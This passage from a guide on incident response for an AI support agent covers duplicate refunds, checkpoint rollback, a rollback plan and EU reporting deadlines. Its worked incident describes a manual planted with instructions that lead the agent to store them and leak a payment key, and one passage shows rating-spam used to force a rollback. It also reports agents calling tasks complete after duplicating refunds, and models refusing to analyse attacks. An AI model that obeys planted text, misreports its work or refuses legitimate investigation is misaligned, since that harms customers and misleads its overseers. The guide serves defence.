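The last column applies only if the payment company honours keys, and many services don't. In *UndoBench*, which mainly tested two small open models, blind retry duplicated actions in 53 per cent of trials. Attaching keys reduced this only to 45 per cent, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that honoured them. Keys eliminated duplicates on those three tasks.

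Stronger models usually check whether an action went through before repeating it. In Li's tests, the six leading models duplicated an action 0.5 per cent of the time when it had gone through and only the response was missing, but 56 per cent of the time when the request was still in progress. In the second case, they typically looked, found nothing and sent the request again. *RetryBench* (2026) likewise notes that an empty lookup result can mean the action failed, is pending, or has finished but isn't visible yet.

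Li proves that more careful checking can't fully solve this. Suppose a refund request is either lost for good or merely slow. If it is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point or the customer never gets paid. If it is slow and takes longer than that to go through, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen had the request been lost. An agent following any rule that makes it resend a lost request will therefore also resend the slow one and pay the customer twice.

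If the payment company guarantees that a request takes effect within Δ minutes, and its records are never more than λ minutes behind, the agent can wait Δ + λ minutes after the original request and then trust an empty result. In Li's tests with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed 99 per cent of tasks exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so for only 84 per cent. Under the same delays, software that attached keys automatically achieved 94 per cent and took about a minute and a half per task.

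Without a key or a time limit, the agent should leave the refund marked as uncertain and ask a person. The leading models tended to do this when they had no way to look an action up, and duplicated 13 per cent of such actions after a fault. When a lookup existed but was out of date, they relied on it and duplicated 31 per cent. The retailer should therefore tell the agent how out of date each lookup may be. It should also switch off automatic retries in the software that sends requests, unless the requests carry keys. Automatic retries without keys cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent, because they repeated the action before the model received any sign of a fault.

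Recovery also requires finding out whether an interrupted action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, deliberately crashed an agent's software at various points. The full system, which combined a log, keys and reconciliation, repeated none of 200 actions after a crash or a replayed request, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. Without reconciliation, the system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where it crashed just after an action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A customer in that position might wait indefinitely for an answer about a refund that had already been paid. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the version with no safeguards, a slowdown that a retailer paying a few hundred refunds a day would hardly notice.

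The retailer's daily check for refunds with no matching return should also look for returns refunded twice, because the agent's reports won't show them. Li's agents reported the task as complete in 90 per cent of the runs in which they duplicated something.

### Going back with what the agent has learned

Some failures call for another attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) distinguishes retrying after the agent chose the wrong tool, which corrects the mistake, from retrying after a payment succeeded, which duplicates the payment. When the plan was wrong, the restored agent also needs to be given the reason, or it may follow the same plan again.

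*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and working files at every decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a summary of what it tried and what turned out to be wrong. The system restores the files and context together, then adds the summary. It doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, so their outside effects don't happen again. But it can't reverse network requests or calls to other services made after the checkpoint, and the agent may repeat those.

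In one test, an agent repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately faulty test files. An agent that continued from there never recreated the original files exactly. Another that restarted from the beginning, with notes, failed to satisfy all ten requirements in 26 attempts. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept the library repairs, changed the setting and passed.

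*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes *rollback-induced reflection*, which gives the agent less control. The agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer, a separate call to the same model, decides whether to approve it. The reviewer also inspects the run at intervals, more often when the run seems to be going badly. If it approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint from which the agent can avoid the problem, to keep as much good work as possible.

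The scheduled reviews address a real weakness, since an agent that overlooks evidence of its mistake won't ask to go back. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the record contained such evidence before the run ended, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

Both papers tested their methods without the notes or without the restored environment. The table gives the share of tasks completed. AgentRewind was tested on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and rollback-induced reflection was tested on simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3.

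| | AgentRewind | Rollback-induced reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without going back | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Go back without notes | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Keep notes but leave the environment as it is | 43.9% | 70.5% |
| Go back with notes | 87.8% | 76.8% |

In the test that produced the 43.9 per cent figure, the system rewound the agent's context but not its changes to the files, and the agent did much worse than it did without rewinding. The retailer's support agent risks a similar drop in performance after any restore, because restoring it does not undo the refunds it has issued or the e-mails it has sent.

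The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised success from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. Across three benchmarks, rollback-induced reflection beat the best competing method by an average of 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model, though it did worse in one of the nine model and benchmark combinations. In AgentRewind's engineering tasks, the agent also received feedback after each attempt on which requirement it had failed, and a support agent rarely gets feedback that clear.

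### Which notes to keep

Notes from a failed attempt can be wrong about the restored state. If the agent wrote "the claim form is complete" and the restore then removed the form, the note is false. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the goal, facts about how the environment works, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure, but exclude any claim about the current state. Observations that depended on an undone action need checking again. Yu and colleagues also record the conditions of each failure, since "the refund tool timed out during an outage" is more useful than "the refund tool doesn't work".

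This rule suits an environment that is restored along with the agent. It would be dangerous for a payment, because the agent would forget that "this customer has received £60", a claim about the current state that is still true after the restore, and issue a second refund. The agent should get such facts from the log of irreversible actions or from the payment company, never from its own summary.

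| Note from the failed attempt | After the restart |
|---|---|
| "The courier's form rejects postcodes with a space" | Keep it, because it describes how a tool works |
| "The claim form is complete" | Check again, because the restore may have removed the form |
| "The customer has received £60" | Replace it with the entry in the log |
| "Buyers of this blender needn't return it" | Quarantine it and find out where it came from |

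The blender note shows how a lesson can contaminate a clean checkpoint. If the agent had read the altered manual during the failed run, its summary could record the false policy as a fact about the shop. Because the notes are stored outside the checkpoint, every later rollback would preserve them. Neither paper tested its system against planted text, so their gains don't measure this risk.

These notes need the same source labels as persistent memory. After an ordinary failure, such as a badly filled-in form, the agent can keep its notes. After a suspected attack, it should restart with the log of irreversible actions but without its notes, even if it then repeats a few harmless mistakes.

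## What a rollback plan has to specify

An attack can damage several parts of a deployment at once, and staff who repair them in the wrong order may have to start again. If the retailer gives its refund tool a new key while the agent is still following a note the attacker planted, the agent may leak the new key too. A rollback plan therefore has to cover each component and the order in which to repair them.

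### The contents of the plan

The plan needs eight entries for each component. Staff use four of them in the first hour, and the retailer might fill them in like this:

| Component | Trigger | Who may act alone | Containment | Restore point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings | Staff reject more than 5% of the agent's refund requests, or the daily tests fall below their limit | On-call engineer | Stop the rollout and switch off refunds | Last configuration that passed its tests, plus later security fixes |
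| Retrieval store | An answer contradicts the published returns policy | Duty manager | Stop the import and exclude the suspect supplier's documents | Last copy from before the intruder's first login |
| Persistent memory | The agent acts on a note that staff can't trace to a customer or a policy | Duty manager | Stop memory writing and hide the suspect notes | Last copy from before the first bad note, plus later notes that pass a check |
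| Credentials | A key appears in a log or reply, or someone uses it from an unfamiliar address | On-call engineer or finance lead | Revoke the key | None; the retailer issues a new key |
| Tool actions | More than 20 refunds in a day have no matching return | Anyone on duty | Switch off the tool | A separate backup for the order database; none for payments |
| Running agent | A crash interrupts a refund | On-call engineer | Hold the run and switch off automatic retries | Last checkpoint, plus the log of irreversible actions |

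The other four entries cover the repair and what comes after it.

| Component | Recovery procedure | Test for reopening | People to tell | Harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and settings | Send traffic back to the old configuration and reapply fixes | The full test suite, including refunds that customers deserve | The provider, and customers who got bad answers | Bad advice that customers have followed |
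| Retrieval store | Index clean originals | The original question in several wordings | The supplier, and customers who read the false text | Goods that customers threw away because of it |
| Persistent memory | Remove the bad notes and repair what the agent derived from them | A replay of the failed conversation, and a count of the good notes | Customers whose preferences have gone | Decisions that people made on the agent's word |
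| Credentials | Remove whatever the thief created, then purge the copies | The old key fails, and the new one works only from the retailer's servers | The key's issuer; the data regulator and customers if the thief read personal data | Disclosure of anything the key could read |
| Tool actions | Cancel, refund or correct each action | Every refund matches a return | The payment company and everyone affected | Money that has gone, and messages that people have read |
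| Running agent | Check with the outside system, then resume | A crash just after a dummy refund doesn't cause a second one | The customer who is waiting | The delay |

Staff should set numerical triggers in advance, but some incidents won't fit any of them. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a scoring method from OWASP's incident guide for generative AI. Staff rate the incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on five criteria: its effect on the AI's performance, on data, on availability, and on reputation and finances, and the work the repair will take. The highest rating becomes the overall severity. This is better than an average, which would make a serious leak of addresses look minor if the agent had otherwise worked perfectly.

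The person authorised to act needs a deputy and the right passwords. In CoSAI's sample table of roles, an engineer takes a model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and lawyers advise. Waiting for legal advice may be reasonable before shutting down a whole service, but it is too slow for disabling a refund tool. Microsoft advises organisations never to penalise someone for raising an alarm early, since a late escalation can do far more harm than a needless one.

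The plan should also list out-of-hours phone numbers for the provider, the payment company and the hosting company. The lack of such a contact apparently caused most of PocketOS's delay. Staff need a copy of the plan stored outside the systems it covers.

### A worked incident

This case combines the retailer's earlier problems. Suppose its payment key works from any address, and its agent keeps both shared notes on procedures and notes about individual customers.

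On Friday night the import brings in a kettle manual that an intruder has altered. The intruder has added that buyers of faulty kettles needn't return them, and that the agent should send the refund tool's error report to any customer whose refund is slow. On Saturday the agent answers a question from the manual and saves both instructions in its shared notes. At 16:05 on Monday the intruder poses as a customer with a slow refund. The agent follows its note and pastes the error report, which contains the payment key, into the chat. From 16:30 the intruder uses the key to send a £50 refund to a stolen card every 15 minutes. The agent has meanwhile refunded £30 each to nine genuine customers who kept their kettles.

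| Time | What staff do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:30 | The daily check alerts the duty manager and the on-call engineer | It lists over 70 refunds with no matching return |
| 08:34 | The duty manager takes command. The engineer pauses log deletion and copies the live sessions, notes and index | The copies take four minutes |
| 08:38 | The engineer switches off the refund tool and its error reports | Staff take over refunds |
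| 08:45 | The finance lead watches the payment company's log | Another refund goes through, so somebody else has the key |
| 08:52 | The finance lead revokes the key and tests it | The old key fails, and the thief's refunds stop at 66 |
| 08:55 | The engineer stops memory writing, summaries and the import. Staff take over questions about returns | The agent still answers other product questions |
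| 09:00 | The finance lead asks the payment company to cancel recent refunds | It cancels the latest 21, worth £1,050 |
| 09:40 | Staff find the key in Monday's reply and review everything the thief did with it | The thief also read 1,900 customers' names and addresses |
| 10:20 | Staff trace the reply to the shared note and the note to the manual | They quarantine all of that supplier's documents |
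| 11:30 | The supplier shuts out the intruder, who first logged in on Friday afternoon | Thursday night's copy is known-good |
| 12:45 | The engineer indexes Thursday's versions of the supplier's documents | This replaces two altered manuals |
| 13:15 | Staff read the 34 notes that the agent based on those documents after Friday's import | They quarantine three and rewrite one |
| 14:30 | Staff contact the 31 customers who heard the false policy | The nine who received money keep it |
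| 16:00 | The engineer replays the failed conversations, then runs the full tests overnight with a dummy tool and key | All the tests pass |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The agent resumes answering questions about returns | Staff read a sample of its answers |
| Thursday 10:00 | The engineer restarts the import and memory writing. The privacy officer reports the breach | The retailer meets its 72-hour deadline |
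| Following Monday | Refunds resume with a restricted key and an error report that no longer prints it | Staff approve each refund |

The retailer stops the theft 22 minutes after the alert, well within Microsoft's target of reducing active harm in the first hour. Microsoft allows another 24 hours to look for related cases and extend the temporary measures, and longer to fix the cause.

The thief keeps £2,250, and the nine kettles cost another £270. An hourly check with the same limit would have raised the alert by 22:00 on Monday. The same response would then have prevented 42 of the thief's refunds, worth £2,100. The retailer would therefore gain more from an earlier alert than from a faster response.

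### Evidence first, if it takes minutes

CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft puts containment before investigation. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because copying a store is much quicker than investigating it. The thief is taking £200 an hour, so the four minutes of copying cost the retailer about £13. If copying would take three hours, staff should switch off the tool first, which destroys no evidence.

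Other containment steps do destroy evidence. For applications with memory, CoSAI suggests resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. Either would have deleted the note that linked the leaked key to the kettle manual, along with the agent's good notes. The retailer can contain a bad note just as well by stopping writes to memory and hiding the note from the agent.

Staff should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, such as live sessions and logs that are about to expire. For each copy, they should record who made it, when they made it, and its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code will no longer match. The copies contain customers' details and perhaps working keys, so few people should have access to them.

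Investigators can only copy what the application recorded. Microsoft notes that privacy measures such as minimal logging and short retention leave less evidence, and that organisations should resolve this conflict between privacy and evidence before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest treating conversation logs as a sensitive archive, restricting access, setting a fixed deletion date, and masking personal details where possible. If the retailer had kept logs for only two days, Saturday's conversation would have been gone by the time of the alert.

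Staff may want an LLM's help reading the logs. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, a model's safety training can make it refuse to analyse an attack, so investigators need access to an alternative model. CoSAI warns that an attacker can also target AI tools used in an investigation. The planted text could mislead the investigators' model as it misled the agent, so that model should run in isolation, without access to the retailer's tools.

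### What goes wrong if two steps change places

Suppose the engineer had replaced the key before switching off the refund tool. At 08:38 the old key stops working and the tool fetches its replacement. The thief's next request, at 08:45, fails. But the planted note and the error report are still in use, so the thief soon gets the new key by returning to the chat and complaining of a slow refund. Staff think the leak is over because they tested the old key and it failed.

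Switching off the tool first also helped staff diagnose the problem. When a refund went through at 08:45 anyway, they knew the agent couldn't have sent it.

The retailer stops the agent from writing to memory before staff list the suspect notes, because otherwise the agent could add another bad note after they finish the list. It cleans the manual before the memory so that the agent can't copy the same false rule from the altered text back into memory.

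Staff can't repair most outside effects until they know whom the false policy reached. Repairs with a time limit should start earlier, as the cancellations did at 09:00. Staff should settle the kettle refunds before the agent can pay refunds again, because otherwise a customer who is dealing with staff could also ask the agent and might be refunded twice.

The tests come after the last repair because a later change could invalidate the results staff rely on. Features then return in order of increasing potential harm, from answers to payments.

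### CoSAI's framework and Japan's AI-IRS

Both frameworks build on NIST's general guidance. CoSAI's is close to a working manual, with checklists, roles and sample playbooks. Japan AISI's AI-IRS is a concept for systems that operators could build, and it leaves detailed procedures to later guides.

AI-IRS judges a deployment on *observability*, which is how well an operator can see what the system read, decided and did, and *controllability*, which is how precisely the operator can limit the damage. An operator with control but little observability will tend to shut down too much because it doesn't know which part is at fault. Japan AISI therefore recommends containing an incident in the smallest possible unit.

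| Type of system | Containment in CoSAI's framework | Containment in AI-IRS |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Check inputs, filter outputs, make answers less random | Switch to another version or model |
| With memory | Isolate the session, reset the memory, purge the history | Block memory writing as a separate unit |
| With a retrieval store | Quarantine the source and check what searches return | Isolate the bad data or switch to a backup store |
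| Agent with tools | Disable tools and tighten permissions | Cut off the affected tool or module and leave the rest running |

AI-IRS is better for keeping a shop open if the operator can find the right unit. Otherwise, CoSAI's broader measures are safer. In the worked incident, the retailer had to stop every refund at 08:38 because nobody knew about the kettle manual until 10:20.

CoSAI gives more help with roles. Its sample table assigns work to the incident commander, engineers, lawyers and communications staff. Japan AISI mainly says that senior executives should lead the preparation and fund it. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. If the plan doesn't put one of them in charge, each may wait for another to act.

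CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, the servers and standard safeguards. Operators are responsible for prompts, filtering in the application, compliance and detecting incidents. This division leaves out much of what an operator needs from a provider during a recovery. The retailer's contract should state how quickly the provider will supply logs, clear a cache or confirm that it has changed nothing.

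Japan AISI describes a hypothetical scenario, very like the retailer's, that shows what happens without such terms. An attacker plants text in a shop's FAQ, and the shop's AI support agent tells every caller that returns are free. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the company that adapted the model finds nothing wrong in its own logs, and the shop suspends the AI because nobody can find the cause. In the better version, monitoring detects the change to the FAQ and switches to a backup copy. This works only if the backup is clean and the monitor can distinguish an attack from a genuine change of policy.

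Neither framework gives an operator much help with recovering money that has already been paid out. CoSAI's recovery steps cover restoring the service in phases, closer monitoring, communication with users and business continuity, but not how to reverse a payment. Japan AISI discusses a related legal question using a United Nations model law on automated contracts, under which a system's action normally counts as the action of whoever uses the system. However, the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the system's user didn't reasonably expect it. Where a country has adopted such a rule, a customer who innocently accepted the kettle refund would be in a much stronger position than the intruder who planted the text.

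NIST is also preparing a profile of its cybersecurity framework for AI. According to Japan AISI, the profile calls for analysing model logs and suspending a compromised system's autonomy. The retailer's plan includes both measures, but it also needs the compensation steps that the general guidance leaves out.

### Whether rollback should be automatic

Japan AISI proposes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would work out the cause of an incident, choose the smallest effective containment and learn from the result. In one of its scenarios, the system finds mislabelled training data and restores the model before any person gets involved. CoSAI recommends approval from senior staff at key stages of recovery. The argument for doing without approval runs as follows:

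1. The longer a fault continues, the more harm it does.
2. A program can act in seconds, while a person may be asleep.
3. The program can reliably tell that something is wrong and what to roll back.
4. A mistaken rollback does little harm.
5. So the program should roll back without waiting for a person.

The worked incident supports the first two premises, since the thief worked all night and nobody looked until morning.

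Premise 3 combines the ability to detect a problem with the ability to find its cause. A program can easily count refunds with no matching return, but finding what caused them is much harder. In MemSecBench, agents had to find the unsafe memory themselves, and they often missed it or lost good memories. Japan AISI reports no tests of its incident judge.

Premise 4 is the weakest. An automatic rollback of the retailer's memory could overwrite the note that investigators need. Copying the memory first would solve this, but the rollback would still remove every good note written since the restore point. If the alarm was false, the retailer would lose those notes for no benefit.

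An attacker could also trigger the rollback on purpose. Suppose last week's release added a check that blocks refunds for items that customers haven't returned, and the system rolls back automatically when too many customers rate their conversations badly. The attacker opens 200 chats and gives each the lowest rating. The system rolls back to the release without the check, and the attacker asks for refunds without returning the items.

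The case for human approval also rests on a weak assumption, that a person will decide better. A manager who gets an unfamiliar alert at three in the morning may approve whatever action is suggested. Approval is worth the delay only if the approver has the evidence, knows what the rollback will discard and has practised making the decision.

These objections apply much less to containment. If a program switches off refunds by mistake, staff have to process refunds by hand for an hour, but no data is lost. An attacker could still use false alarms to keep refunds offline, but that does less damage than making the system discard a security check. The retailer should therefore let software switch off the refund tool and pause memory writing, and have a person decide when to switch them back on.

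A program can return traffic to an earlier model or prompt without human approval if the old configuration includes all current security fixes and the trigger is hard for outsiders to manipulate. Failed requests caused by a new release would be a better trigger than customer ratings. A person should approve any rollback of documents, memories or databases, after the software has copied their current state.

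### Legal deadlines for reporting

The law may set a deadline before the retailer understands what happened. The main European duties, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Duty | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-data breach, to the regulator (GDPR) | The company that decides how and why to use the data | 72 hours after it becomes aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
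| Personal-data breach, to the people affected (GDPR) | The same company | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Normally 15 days; 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Exploited flaw or severe security incident (Cyber Resilience Act) | The manufacturer of a digital product | Warning in 24 hours and full notice in 72, with a final report later |

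The GDPR is the EU's main data-protection law, and Britain has its own version. In the worked incident, staff learn at 09:40 on Tuesday that the thief has read customers' addresses, so the report is due by 09:40 on Friday. The retailer can send what it knows by then and add details later. It should also require its suppliers to report breaches to it promptly, since one that stores its data may discover the theft first.

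A plan that already gives a deadline of 96 hours is wrong, because the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline still applies. According to CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus*, a proposed amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the regulator only when the risk is high. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own. The proposal has been confused with the AI Omnibus, which has a similar name but is already in force and amends the AI Act.

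The AI Omnibus postponed some of the EU AI Act's requirements. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in Annex I products, which have their own EU safety laws, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026.

This leaves some doubt about when companies must start reporting incidents. In 2025 the European Commission expected the reporting duty in Article 73 to apply from August 2026. The timeline gives no new date for that article, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the main requirements for those have been postponed. Meghnagi and colleagues say the Act's binding rules take effect in 2026, which seems too early for most of the high-risk rules. A company that makes high-risk systems should get legal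 advice on the date and prepare its reporting procedure now.

The Act also uses "provider" for a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so an operator can be a provider under the Act even if it rents the model. The retailer's support agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Wrong refunds are also much less serious than the examples in 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), which include deaths and significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

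The manufacturers' duty took effect on 11 September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The duty could apply to the retailer if the retailer sold an own-brand smart kettle whose software had the security flaw.

One incident can start several of these deadlines at different times. Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that authorities may treat the first report as the official account and judge all later reports against it. The retailer should have one person keep the factual record, and each report should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect. If the retailer writes on Tuesday that "only the refund tool was affected", it will have to explain on Friday why it had also lost 1,900 addresses.

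### Rehearsing the plan

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, which are discussions of a hypothetical incident. It also suggests technical drills, simulated attacks, and exercises that include business staff and regulatory notices. Meghnagi and colleagues want at least one tabletop exercise within the first 90 days of preparation, ideally about a planted document that makes the system leak data.

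There is little evidence that these exercises work. Neither CoSAI nor Meghnagi and colleagues present measurements showing that teams recover faster after rehearsing. The main argument for technical drills is that they would have exposed the problems behind past failures. PocketOS might have learned how long it would wait if it had made a practice call to Railway's out-of-hours contact. Repair rates in MemSecBench also varied so widely between combinations of software and model that an operator has to try its own repair to know whether it works.

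The retailer needs to rehearse through both discussion and a technical drill, because a discussion can reveal that two managers each expect the other to revoke a key but can't show whether the revocation works. For the drill, the retailer could copy its system, add a false but harmless sentence to a manual, let the agent save that sentence as a note, and leave a dummy payment key in a reply. The staff on duty would then work from the written plan, without help from whoever wrote it.

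The retailer should record how long staff take to notice the fault, switch off the tool and revoke the dummy key. It should also record how many good notes they lose and how many copies of the key they miss. Suppose revocation takes 95 minutes in the first drill because the only engineer with the login is on holiday. The retailer gives two more people access, and the next drill takes 12 minutes. This is good evidence that the change helped, though some of the improvement may come from staff already knowing the scenario. The third drill should use a different fault and start on a Saturday night.
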